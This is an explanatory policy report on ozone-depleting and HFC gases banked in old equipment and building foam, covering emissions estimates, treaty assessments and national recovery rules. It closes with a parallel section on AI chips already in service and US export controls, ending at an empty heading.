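Leaving the banks alone from 2020 delays ozone recovery by six years and adds about 9 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions. By comparison, the European Union's planned cuts in greenhouse gases from 2019 to 2030 total about 7 billion tonnes, according to the paper. Not acting in 2000 had already added another seven years of delay and 25 billion tonnes.

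Subtracting the scenarios from one another gives the emissions of each gas:

| Gas | Escaped 2000–2020 (kt) | Still to escape by 2100 (kt) | CO2-equivalent, 2000–2020 (billion tonnes) | CO2-equivalent, 2020–2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1,245 | 1,323 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| CFC-12 | 1,864 | 291 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| CFC-113 | 41 | 5 | 0.2 | Under 0.1 |

About three-quarters of the climate damage between 2000 and 2020 came from CFC-12, mostly from cooling equipment that technicians could have emptied. Two-thirds of the remaining bank is CFC-11, mostly in foam that is far harder to reach. The delay therefore left a smaller bank, made up mostly of the gas that costs the most to collect.

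According to the table, about 1.6 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 will still escape. The banks must hold more than that, because some foam will still contain gas in 2100. A 2020 CFC-11 bank of about 1.4 to 1.5 million tonnes, leaking 3 per cent a year, would reproduce both the table's CFC-11 total and the 32 kilotonnes of emissions that the team projected for 2030.

The paper uses lower GWPs than NOAA's 2022 values. With NOAA's values, the remaining damage rises from 9 billion to about 12 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and the damage between 2000 and 2020 rises from 25 billion to about 31 billion.

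#### How far these figures are upper limits

The team says nobody could have destroyed every tonne. Some of the gas can be collected, and the team suggests burying old foam carefully in landfills instead of shredding it, so that the soil can break down some of the gas. If the benefit is roughly proportional to the amount destroyed, destroying a quarter of the banks in 2020 would have brought ozone recovery forward by about a year and a half.

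The estimate for 2000 is even more idealised, because it assumes no CFC emissions after that year. Destroying the banks of 2000 would not have stopped the factories that could still lawfully make CFCs until 2010. Reported production in 2003 alone was equivalent to nearly 0.7 billion tonnes of CO2, using the paper's GWPs. A programme that dealt only with old equipment therefore could not have prevented all of the 25 billion tonnes.

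Destroying the gas in equipment still in use can also harm the climate. Foam in a wall saves energy, and removing it early means heating or cooling the building more until someone replaces it. Lickley and her colleagues advise considering the whole life of such products before deciding whether to recover the gas, and they argue most firmly for recovering it from discarded and obsolete stock.

The case for acting on banks is still getting stronger. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. Most of this decline came from gases that leave the air quickly, such as methyl chloroform, a solvent that lasts only about five years. CFC levels had fallen only slightly by 2020, and growth in HCFCs partly offset the overall decline. Further recovery depends increasingly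 on CFCs, which old equipment and foam are still releasing.

### Shorter lifetimes and other unexplained gases

The 2020 model used fixed lifetimes. A year later, Lickley and colleagues used the model to estimate the lifetimes of CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 together with the banks. All three estimates were shorter than the values an international review recommended in 2013.

| Gas | Lifetime in the 2021 model (years, 95% range) | Recommended in 2013 (years) |
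|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 49.1 (44.1 to 54.6) | 52 |
| CFC-12 | 84.7 (76.7 to 95.5) | 102 |
| CFC-113 | 79.9 (74.0 to 88.7) | 93 |

They estimated CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 together because the same processes destroy all three in the stratosphere. Of the seven computer models they used, those that gave a short lifetime for CFC-11 also tended to give short ones for the others. Much of the result depends on this link. When the team dropped it, the estimated lifetimes of CFC-11 and CFC-113 moved back towards the model average, though that of CFC-12 stayed well below it. The estimated bank of CFC-11 also became larger, and the unexplained emissions of CFC-11 became smaller.

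The 2080 recovery date could therefore move earlier or later. With shorter lifetimes, CFCs disappear from the air sooner, and the 2021 version of the model also implies smaller banks. But shorter lifetimes also mean larger unexplained emissions, which would delay recovery for as long as they continued.

The estimate of unexplained CFC-12 emissions is the least certain of the three. The 95 per cent range for 2014–2016 just includes zero, although the rise since 2002–2012 is 18.0 kilotonnes a year (range 11.8 to 22.7). Most chemical plants that make CFC-11 also make CFC-12, so illegal producers of one would be likely to release some of the other. Total CFC-12 emissions fell throughout, with no sudden rise like the one in CFC-11. The only sign of a problem was that they fell more slowly than the model's estimate of emissions from the bank.

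CFC-113 has almost no bank, so uncertainty about the bank can't explain much of any unexpected emissions. Factories may still legally make it as feedstock, and experts had assumed that about 0.5 per cent leaks. Factories made about 131 kilotonnes in 2014, so about 0.7 kilotonnes would have leaked. The 2020 paper estimated actual emissions at about 7.3 kilotonnes a year, ten times as much.

Part of the answer may be that feedstock leaks more than previously assumed. An April 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), puts emissions from feedstocks at about 3.6 per cent. On 131 kilotonnes that would be 4.7 kilotonnes, within the uncertainty range of the 2020 estimate. But the 3.6 per cent is for ozone-depleting feedstocks in general, and CFC-113 may leak more or less.

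### Why the official recovery date moved by 17 years

The treaty's scientists publish an assessment every four years. The 2006 assessment projected that chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2049, and the 2022 assessment projected 2066. No change in the treaty explains the 17-year delay in the projected date.

Lickley and colleagues worked out why in a 2024 paper. Assessment scientists had changed the formula for estimating stratospheric chlorine from gas concentrations at ground level, so the team first applied the newest formula to every assessment, which reduced the difference to 12.6 years. They then replaced the older assessments' inputs with those of 2022, step by step, and recorded how far the date moved each time.

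| Cause | Delay (years) |
|---|---|
| New methods of calculating banks | About 4 |
| Revised lifetimes for some gases | About 3.5 |
| Higher emissions of carbon tetrachloride than expected | About 3 |
| Updated measurements of the air | About 1 |
| Everything else | About 1 |
| Total with the same formula | 12.6 |

Carbon tetrachloride is a raw material for making other chemicals, and little of it goes into banks. The 2006 assessment projected that its emissions would reach zero by 2015, but the 2022 assessment started its projection from 45 kilotonnes in 2020 and assumed that emissions of 15 kilotonnes a year would continue indefinitely after 2030.

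The assessments used three successive methods to estimate banks. The 2006 assessment calculated the release fraction that would take TEAP's counted banks for 2002 to its projected banks for 2015. The next three assessments started from the counted bank for 2008 and used measured emissions to work out how fast the gas was escaping. The 2022 assessment switched to the Bayesian method for CFC-11, CFC-12 and halon-1301. Lickley's team had extended that method to HCFCs and halons the same year, and their results again suggested larger banks.

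The 2024 paper attributes the larger bank estimates mainly to allowing for unreported production. The four years therefore depend partly on the same assumption that drives the 2020 results. They also reflect a change in what scientists believed about old equipment, and don't mean that the equipment began to leak more.

Governments had little warning of the delay. The published date stayed between 2046 and 2050 through four assessments because changes in the formula happened to cancel out the worsening estimates of gas in the air. Had the formula stayed the same, the date would have been 2 to 4 years later with each assessment. The full delay appeared in 2022, 14 years after the parties first authorised pilot projects to destroy banks.

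### The 2022 dates and the next assessment

The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The latest complete assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as summarised in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

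The Antarctic date of 2066 is for ozone, while the 2066 in the previous section is for chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes. The two match by coincidence. Ozone also depends on temperature and air movements, so it may not return to its old level in the same year as chlorine does.

IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reported that in November 2025 scientists at NASA and NOAA expected the Antarctic ozone hole to recover around the late 2060s, as emissions from old insulation and landfills taper off. The Pulse of NH reported a date in the 2070s in 2026, which may be a revision or a looser statement of the same estimate.

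Reported use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to the April 2026 feedstock study, though governments had expected it to shrink. At current rates, Down To Earth reports, leaks from this use could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, to about 2073. Lickley's team calculated a delay of about the same length over Antarctica from leaving the CFC banks alone after 2020. Governments could reduce feedstock leaks by regulating a limited number of factories, whereas most of the remaining CFC-11 is in the walls of buildings.

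## 2023–2026: Rules for the HCFCs and HFCs now in equipment

The CFC-11 in building walls dates from the first generation of chemicals, but most of the refrigerant in working machines today is an HCFC or an HFC. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the treaty, limits their production and bulk trade but not the gas inside equipment. Governments had made the same choice in 1987, and by 2016 they knew how much trouble the CFC banks had caused.

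Since 2023 the parties have studied how to manage refrigerant throughout a machine's life, but duties to repair leaks or recover gas still come from national and EU law.

### How the Kigali Amendment counts HFCs

The negotiators added HFCs to the list of controlled substances and kept the 1987 definition of that term. They changed the unit, so governments add up their HFCs in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, using the GWPs set in the treaty.

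Suppose a country imports a million room air conditioners, each filled at the factory with a kilogram of HFC-32. The treaty gives HFC-32 a GWP of 675, so the machines hold 675,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, none of which counts toward the importing country's consumption. If the machines later leak 5 per cent of their gas a year and the country imports cylinders to replace it, the replacement gas adds 33,750 tonnes a year to its consumption.

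According to the UNEP-led Cool Coalition, Denise San Valentin of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition told a panel that countries increasingly examine the equipment entering their markets as well as refrigerant imports, partly to understand future demand.

The limits tighten in steps, which the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out:

| Parties | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
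| Most developed countries | 10% below baseline in 2019 | 85% below baseline by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% below baseline by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia | Freeze in 2028 | 85% below baseline by 2047 |

The amendment lets countries keep producing and consuming HFCs at 15 to 20 per cent of the baseline indefinitely, so it needed no separate servicing allowance like the one for HCFCs. Owners of old machines can compete for that remaining supply. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, but the equipment that manufacturers filled in the peak years will run well into the 2030s.

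The amendment does require the destruction of one substance, HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Governments must ensure that the factories destroy it as far as practicable. So the parties were willing to require destruction at a limited number of chemical plants, but not in millions of kitchens and shops. Even this duty is hard to check. In November 2026 the parties were still discussing a gap between reported HFC-23 emissions and those that scientists infer from measurements of the air.

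### How much gas the machines hold

TEAP's estimate of 16 to 24 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent for today's banks combines ODS and HFCs and includes foam, but other figures give a rough split for refrigerants. TEAP put the refrigerant bank at around 6 million tonnes in 2022, and Lickley's team calculated that less than 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 was still to escape after 2020. About 95 per cent of the refrigerant must therefore be something newer, mostly HCFCs and HFCs.

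The average GWP of the refrigerants in Vietnam's equipment gives a rough way to convert that tonnage into CO2-equivalent. Vietnam's machines held about 49,072 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024, equivalent to 85.2 million tonnes of CO2, as VietnamPlus (2026) reported from a workshop in Hanoi. That makes the average GWP about 1,740, between those of HFC-134a and HCFC-22. If the world's mix is similar, the HCFCs and HFCs in cooling equipment come to about 10 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Adding the 9 to 12 billion that Lickley's team calculated for the remaining CFCs gives 19 to 22 billion, within TEAP's range. The agreement is encouraging, but one country's mix is weak evidence for a world figure, and the sum leaves out HCFCs and HFCs in foam.

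New ODS and HFCs will keep refilling the banks. The 2024 task force expected about 67 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent of them to enter the market by 2100 even if every country complies, about three to four times what the banks hold now.

Vietnam probably loses more refrigerant through leaks from working equipment than through disposal. Discarded equipment there contained 560 tonnes of refrigerant in 2024, or 1.1 per cent of the national bank. If the machines still in use leaked only 2 per cent of their gas, they would have lost nearly 1,000 tonnes. The amount in discarded equipment will grow as the machines age, and the workshop heard a projection of 2,059 tonnes by 2050. For a country whose cooling equipment is mostly young, though, preventing leaks matters at least as much as collecting gas from scrap.

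### From the factory to the furnace

The treaty's bodies call the whole task *life-cycle refrigerant management*. The parties adopted decision XXXV/11 in Nairobi in 2023, asking TEAP to report on the available technologies, obstacles, costs and benefits, and effective policies. A TEAP task force reported in May 2024. Later that year the parties adopted decision XXXVI/2, under which TEAP returned to the subject in its 2026 report.

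The work starts with preventing leaks. Designers choose components that hold pressure, installers fit them properly, and technicians regularly check for leaks. This also saves owners electricity, because a leaking machine uses more of it. *Introduction to Life-Cycle Refrigerant Management* gives the example of a cooling system that loses 10 per cent of its refrigerant and perhaps 15 per cent of its efficiency. Many owners never notice the loss. In many countries, the people who service the machines work seasonally and informally, without certificates or good leak detectors.

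The next step is recovery, during a repair or when the owner scraps the equipment. The technician uses a recovery machine to pump the refrigerant into a special cylinder. Cylinders have to pass safety checks, and there are often too few of them. Nobody pays for the time recovery takes, and a technician who instead opens a valve and vents the refrigerant is unlikely to be caught, even where venting is illegal. Some programmes let technicians swap a full cylinder for an empty one, which saves a trip and avoids a storage problem.

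The recovered gas then needs a purity test before a technician recycles it on site or sends it for reclamation. Transport and processing can make reclaimed refrigerant more expensive than new refrigerant, so it sells poorly until a phase-down raises the price of new refrigerant.

#### Does reclaimed gas replace new gas?

San Valentin argued that reuse helps countries comply because it reduces demand for virgin supply. That is true for a government trying to stay under its limit, but it doesn't necessarily mean that factories make less.

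Suppose a country may consume 100 tonnes of new HFC-134a a year, and its garages want 130. If reclaimers supply the other 30, the garages get all 130 and importers still sell the full 100 tonnes. Reclamation has kept 30 tonnes from escaping at the scrapyard, though that gas can still leak later. It hasn't changed the new supply, and would reduce it only if demand were below the limit, or if reclaimed gas made it politically easier to lower the limit.

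The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024) criticizes companies that sell carbon credits on the assumption that each tonne they reclaim cuts virgin production by a tonne. It calls the claim "entirely unsupported". The example above supports the agency's criticism when the cap is binding.

#### Destruction

Gas that is too contaminated to clean, or that nobody needs, should go to a destruction plant. Most plants burn it, some break it down in a plasma (a very hot, electrically charged gas), and others convert it chemically. Canada submitted a plasma process that uses steam, and TEAP found that it destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of the CFC-11, CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a fed into it, so less than 100 grams escaped from each tonne.

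Distance is often a larger obstacle than technology. A country without a plant has to export the gas, and where the Basel Convention classes it as hazardous waste, the paperwork and freight can cost too much to justify shipping a small quantity. Many countries also treat scrapped cooling equipment as electronic waste, so one authority may be responsible for the refrigerant and another for the rest of the machine.

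### What could halve emissions by 2050

In its May 2026 report for UNEP, TEAP stated that life-cycle refrigerant management "could halve the projected 2050 emissions". It also warned of a growing skills gap and an urgent need for technicians who can handle the newer refrigerants, some of which are flammable.

Halving refrigerant emissions is plausible if countries routinely recover the gas from scrapped machines, but close to impossible at recent recovery rates. To illustrate, this calculation assumes that half of all emissions come from leaks during use and half from scrapped machines. Mercado and Brack assumed that countries would recover 15 to 25 per cent of the gas in decommissioned equipment. Recovering 25 per cent would cut total emissions by 12.5 per cent, so leaks would have to fall by three-quarters to halve the total. If countries recovered 80 per cent, leaks would need to fall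 by only a fifth.

The 2024 task force identified weak policy and enforcement as one reason recovery is difficult. The Environmental Investigation Agency agreed but thought the task force did too little with this finding. The agency also complained that the task force had concentrated on the end of a refrigerant's life, left out emissions from its manufacture, and favoured carbon trading over the Multilateral Fund and producer-responsibility schemes.

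### November 2026: no new duty

The parties adopted 22 decisions in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat mentions none on life-cycle refrigerant management in its summary of the meeting. The closest they came was approving Canada's steam plasma process for concentrated CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs.

Several other outcomes affect banks indirectly:

- The parties discussed better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, but could not agree on a decision, even about extra tools that countries would use voluntarily. They will take it up again in 2027.
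- They adopted no decision on new air-monitoring stations, which scientists want in poorly covered regions, particularly the Global South. Without such stations it is harder to trace an unexpected emission to a country.
- They cut the regular reports of TEAP's foam committee to one every two years, unless the parties need more.

Campaigners had wanted more. Griffins Ochieng', of the Kenyan Centre for Environment Justice and Development, spoke for his group and 13 others. Their priorities included managing refrigerants "from recovery to destruction", according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

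Organisers also prepared the *Kigali +10 Declaration to Advance Global Atmospheric Protection* for the anniversary. Its signatories would promise to support countries with recovery, recycling, reclamation, safe disposal and "end-of-life controls". The text has no tonnages or deadlines, and it would not amend the treaty.

### Three laws that reach existing equipment

The European Union, the United States and Vietnam have gone further than the treaty, each regulating a different stage in the life of the gases.

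The EU's Regulation 2024/590, which replaced its 2009 law on ODS, covers foam already installed in buildings. Since 1 January 2025, owners and contractors who remove foam panels containing ODS during renovation or demolition have had to avoid emissions as far as possible by recovering the foam or the gas in it for reuse or destruction. The same duty applies to laminated boards in wall cavities, but if recovery from these boards is not technically feasible, the owner or contractor must document why and keep the evidence for five years. A companion law, Regulation 2024/573, applies similar rules to foam blown with HFCs.

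This is the first law described here to deal with the hardest part of the bank. It depends on demolition crews knowing what is in a wall and on local officials being willing to question a documented claim that recovery is unfeasible. It does not require owners to open up an intact wall.

In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 required EPA to phase down HFCs and reduce releases from equipment. EPA issued its main rule on existing machines in October 2024. From 1 January 2026, the rule requires owners of systems with at least 15 pounds (about 7 kilograms) of refrigerant to repair leaks above a set annual rate. The rate is 10 per cent for comfort cooling, 20 per cent for commercial refrigeration and 30 per cent for industrial processes. The CFC rules of the 1990s started at 50 pounds and set the rate for supermarkets at 35 per cent. Home and light commercial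 air conditioning is exempt from the new leak rule.

The American rule also creates a market for used gas. From 2029, technicians must use reclaimed HFCs to service supermarket systems, refrigerated transport and automatic ice makers, and reclaimed gas may contain no more than 15 per cent virgin material. This addresses the weakness in the cap example above, since buyers in those sectors can't choose new gas just because it is cheaper. It also again gives sellers an incentive to label new gas as reclaimed.

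These are the terms as EPA issued them. In 2025 the agency proposed loosening a companion rule on refrigerants in new equipment, so the deadlines still years away are less certain.

Vietnam's National Assembly amended its environmental protection law on 21 November 2026, with effect from 1 March 2027. The amendments aim to prevent emissions of controlled substances, promote collection and recycling, and ensure the quality and traceability of recycled refrigerant. VietnamPlus also reports that recycling infrastructure has gaps and that smaller facilities struggle to meet hazardous-waste rules, so the law will do little until technicians have somewhere to take the refrigerant.

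| | EU Regulation 2024/590 | US rule under the AIM Act | Vietnam's amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target here | ODS in building foam | HFCs in larger cooling systems | Controlled refrigerants in general |
| Start | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 for leaks, 2029 for reclaimed gas | 1 March 2027 |
| Main requirement | Recover foam or gas at renovation or demolition | Repair leaks; use reclaimed gas in some sectors | Collect, recycle and trace |
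| Main weakness | Exception where recovery is not feasible | Exempts home air conditioning from leak repair | Too few facilities |

All three governments impose or plan rules for equipment that people already own, which shows that the lack of such rules in the treaty was never a legal barrier. Political backlash has been modest so far, partly because none of the three governments orders owners to switch off working machines.

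### HCFC-141b moves into the walls

HCFC-141b replaced CFC-11 as a foam-blowing agent, and its production is now ending. China's environment ministry allocated no production quota for 2026, and TEAP expects supply to cease.

In January 2026 Helen Walter-Terrinoni, a member of TEAP, and her colleagues published a model of this bank. They calculated how much HCFC-141b should be escaping and compared the result with emissions derived from air measurements. The two matched until 2017 and diverged afterwards.

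A gap like this could have several causes. People may be scrapping refrigerators faster than the model assumes, or crushing the foam in ways that release more gas. Somebody may be making HCFC-141b without reporting it, as happened with CFC-11. Factories that use it as a feedstock may leak more than they should. Only unreported production for foam would breach the treaty's limits, and the gap alone can't show which cause is responsible. If the model fits earlier years well, a general error in its leak rates is less likely, but people may still have changed how they dispose of appliances.

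The model's forecast that most of the remaining HCFC-141b will be in building foam by 2040 is less disputed. Refrigerators last one or two decades and buildings last much longer, so the share left in walls rises as appliances are scrapped. Extraction from buildings is costly, but governments can still collect appliance foam fairly cheaply because refrigerators pass through scrapyards and recycling plants. Each year they wait, less of that foam is left to collect.

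The HCFC-141b in the walls is also worth less to recover than CFC-11. Under the treaty, it has an ozone depletion potential of 0.11 and a GWP of 725, against 1 and 4,750 for CFC-11. A crew does about the same work to extract a kilogram of either gas, but extracting HCFC-141b prevents only a ninth of the ozone damage and less than a sixth of the warming. Even at a carbon price of $35 a tonne, a kilogram of HCFC-141b would earn about $25, far below the cost of $61 to $80 that TEAP calculated in 2009 for gas of only medium difficulty. A legal duty to recover the gas at demolition, like the European one, is therefore more likely than any market to get it recovered.

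### Should the treaty require recovery?

Most of what governments have signed supports the voluntary approach. At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, supporters of the Global Cooling Pledge promised to manage fluorocarbons over their life cycle, "in particular addressing HFCs banks, if feasible" (COP28's wording). The Ozone Secretariat likewise lists national rules requiring recovery, recycling, reclamation and destruction as a "potential" measure, alongside support for regional destruction plants.

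The main argument for leaving these rules to each country is that a treaty obligation would be hard to enforce. Many countries have already banned venting, but their inspectors can't be present every time a technician opens a valve. A treaty obligation would add a reporting duty for governments that lack cylinders, trained staff and destruction plants, without providing any of these. Countries also have very different equipment, so a rule written for European supermarket systems would poorly suit a country that mostly has small household air conditioners.

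The Environmental Investigation Agency wants governments to make recovery and destruction mandatory, with support from the Montreal Protocol, or to make chemical companies responsible through producer schemes. If a company can collect and destroy its gas for a profit, the agency argues, governments should make doing so a condition of selling the gas. The agency also argues that HFC use grew because the treaty phased out CFCs and HCFCs, and that the Vienna Convention obliges the parties to guard against harmful side effects of protecting the ozone layer. The parties relied on that obligation when they added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, so it would be odd for them to disclaim responsibility for the HFCs already in equipment.

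Mandatory rules seem to work best alongside stable funding, as in the producer-responsibility schemes that Mercado and Brack reviewed. The objection that rules are hard to enforce is strongest against a bare ban on venting. It is much weaker against a rule like the American one on reclaimed gas, because inspectors can check a supermarket's purchase records.

Nobody can verify a percentage target, like the one Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009, without knowing the total. According to the Ozone Secretariat, developing countries are still preparing their inventories, with $12 million from the Multilateral Fund.

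A procedural duty would need no such figure. In 1997 the parties required each other to license imports and exports without setting any quantity. They could do the same for recovery by requiring each government to ban venting, certify technicians and keep records of what is collected. Compliance would be easy to verify on paper, and countries would be free to begin with their largest systems. The duty would still need a formal amendment and ratification, and the parties could not agree in Kigali even on voluntary additions to their existing licensing system.

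## AI chips already in service: how many there are and which rules reach them

Governments are still counting the ozone-depleting chemicals in old refrigerators and walls. The stock of AI chips is easier to estimate, because a few companies design most of them and investors watch their sales closely. But few rules apply to chips that owners already have. The main limits on AI chips are American export controls, which until November 2026 dealt mostly with sales and shipments.

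### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many calculations at once, which makes it much faster than an ordinary processor at training and running AI models. American regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For the H100, a widely used chip from Nvidia, the largest designer, this gives

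$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

Analysts express the computing power of AI chips in H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about AI progress, counts a chip as an AI chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips, so a government that controls who has them can influence who builds such models. The United States wants to keep companies based in China from getting enough chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes limits on chips for safety reasons. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction.

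### How many there are

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Together they need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI also estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Both figures rest partly on financial reports and analysts' estimates, because chip companies often don't publish exact sales.

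The total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's calculation from quarterly sales in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Extrapolating that rate through the end of 2026 gives 50 to 66 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

Fast growth also means that most of the stock is new. Total computing power multiplies by 3.3 each year, so the chips in service a year ago provide only 30 per cent of today's total, and those in service two years ago only 9 per cent. If a government ended sales tomorrow, most of the chips left in service would be young. If it let sales continue under new rules, today's unregulated chips would soon be a small share of the total, though their number would stay the same.

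Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Based on the totals above, everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese buyers, held about 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI can't assign a significant part of that remainder to any named owner.

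The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Together with xAI, they probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's best guess. A rule for owners would therefore reach most chips through a few companies, but those companies would have to find out how their customers were using the chips.

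### How long they last

Evidence on how long chips last is much thinner, partly because few chips are old. In their 2025 accounts, the largest cloud companies generally spread the cost of a server over five to six years. That period is a forecast for investors, and a chip can keep working after its owner has written it off.

Some of the best-known data on chip failures comes from Meta, whose engineers described in 2024 how they trained the Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and they traced 220 of the stops to faulty chips or chip memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year, and at that rate half would be gone after seven years. The true rate of permanent failure should be lower, since a restart or a repair fixes many faults.

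Owners will probably retire most chips for economic reasons before the chips fail. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100 for a year costs about $1,200 in electricity. The chip itself cost about $31,000 in 2025, but an owner who has already paid for it can cover the power bill by earning 14 cents an hour from it. When power or space is short, owners replace chips that could still cover their power bills, because newer models do more work per watt. If they couldn't buy newer models, they would have a strong reason to keep the old ones running.

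As newer chips replaced it, the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue fell below 10 per cent by January 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of known clusters, counted 460,904 chips of the H100 generation and 41,208 A100s. The survey covers only a small part of the world's stock, but it shows that some owners have kept the A100, which was Nvidia's best chip in 2021.

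### Rules on new sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may export. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on exporting certain chips to China. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for these chips, but now judges each application separately. Nvidia used this route to sell its H200 chip but has since stopped, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

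A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

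These are export rules. They don't limit how many chips a company can buy and use inside the United States.

### A rule that reaches installed chips

The November rule also covers chips already owned abroad. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but many rented time on them in data centres in neighbouring countries. Under the new rule, anyone outside the United States who uses American chips to give companies based in China, Macau or another restricted country more than 12 million TPP of computing power needs a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

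WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the rule applies to chips that stay where they are. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer", which needs authorisation just as a sale would. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if someone else imported them.

Suppose a data centre operator in Norway bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents them to European firms. In 2027 it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company based in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million, so the operator needs an American licence. If it rented the company only 700, their combined TPP would be 11.1 million and it would not need a licence.

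Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Much of the United States' leverage over old chips therefore comes from their owners' wish to buy new ones.

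BIS now maintains that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023, but the legal basis is uncertain. BIS reasons that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered chips whose output went there. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS's claim of illegality as retroactive. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

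The rule does not restrict most AI chips already in service. Owners don't have to register their chips, and foreign data centres without customers from restricted countries can keep operating as before, though suppliers will ask them to prove who their customers are.

### The Chip Security Act

No law yet requires a chip to reveal its location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would come closest. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the last senator whose agreement was needed allowed it into the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one in early December.

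*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any advanced chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the customer's site or software that makes the chip signal its location.

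The duty applies when a chip changes hands or crosses a border. On the most natural reading, a chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with its buyer would never need a mechanism, but it would if the buyer resold it. The delay exempts more chips. If the bill becomes law this month and Commerce uses the full year, all the chips exported in 2027 could lack a mechanism. At recent growth rates, the world adds more computing power in one year than it had at the start of that year.

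The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, argues that this record should be compulsory because a later treaty would need it. She also objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent the same kind of evasion.

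The other two measures affect existing hardware less directly. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access, which could give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. An earlier version would have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but now they will need American permission.

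#### Can old chips report where they are?

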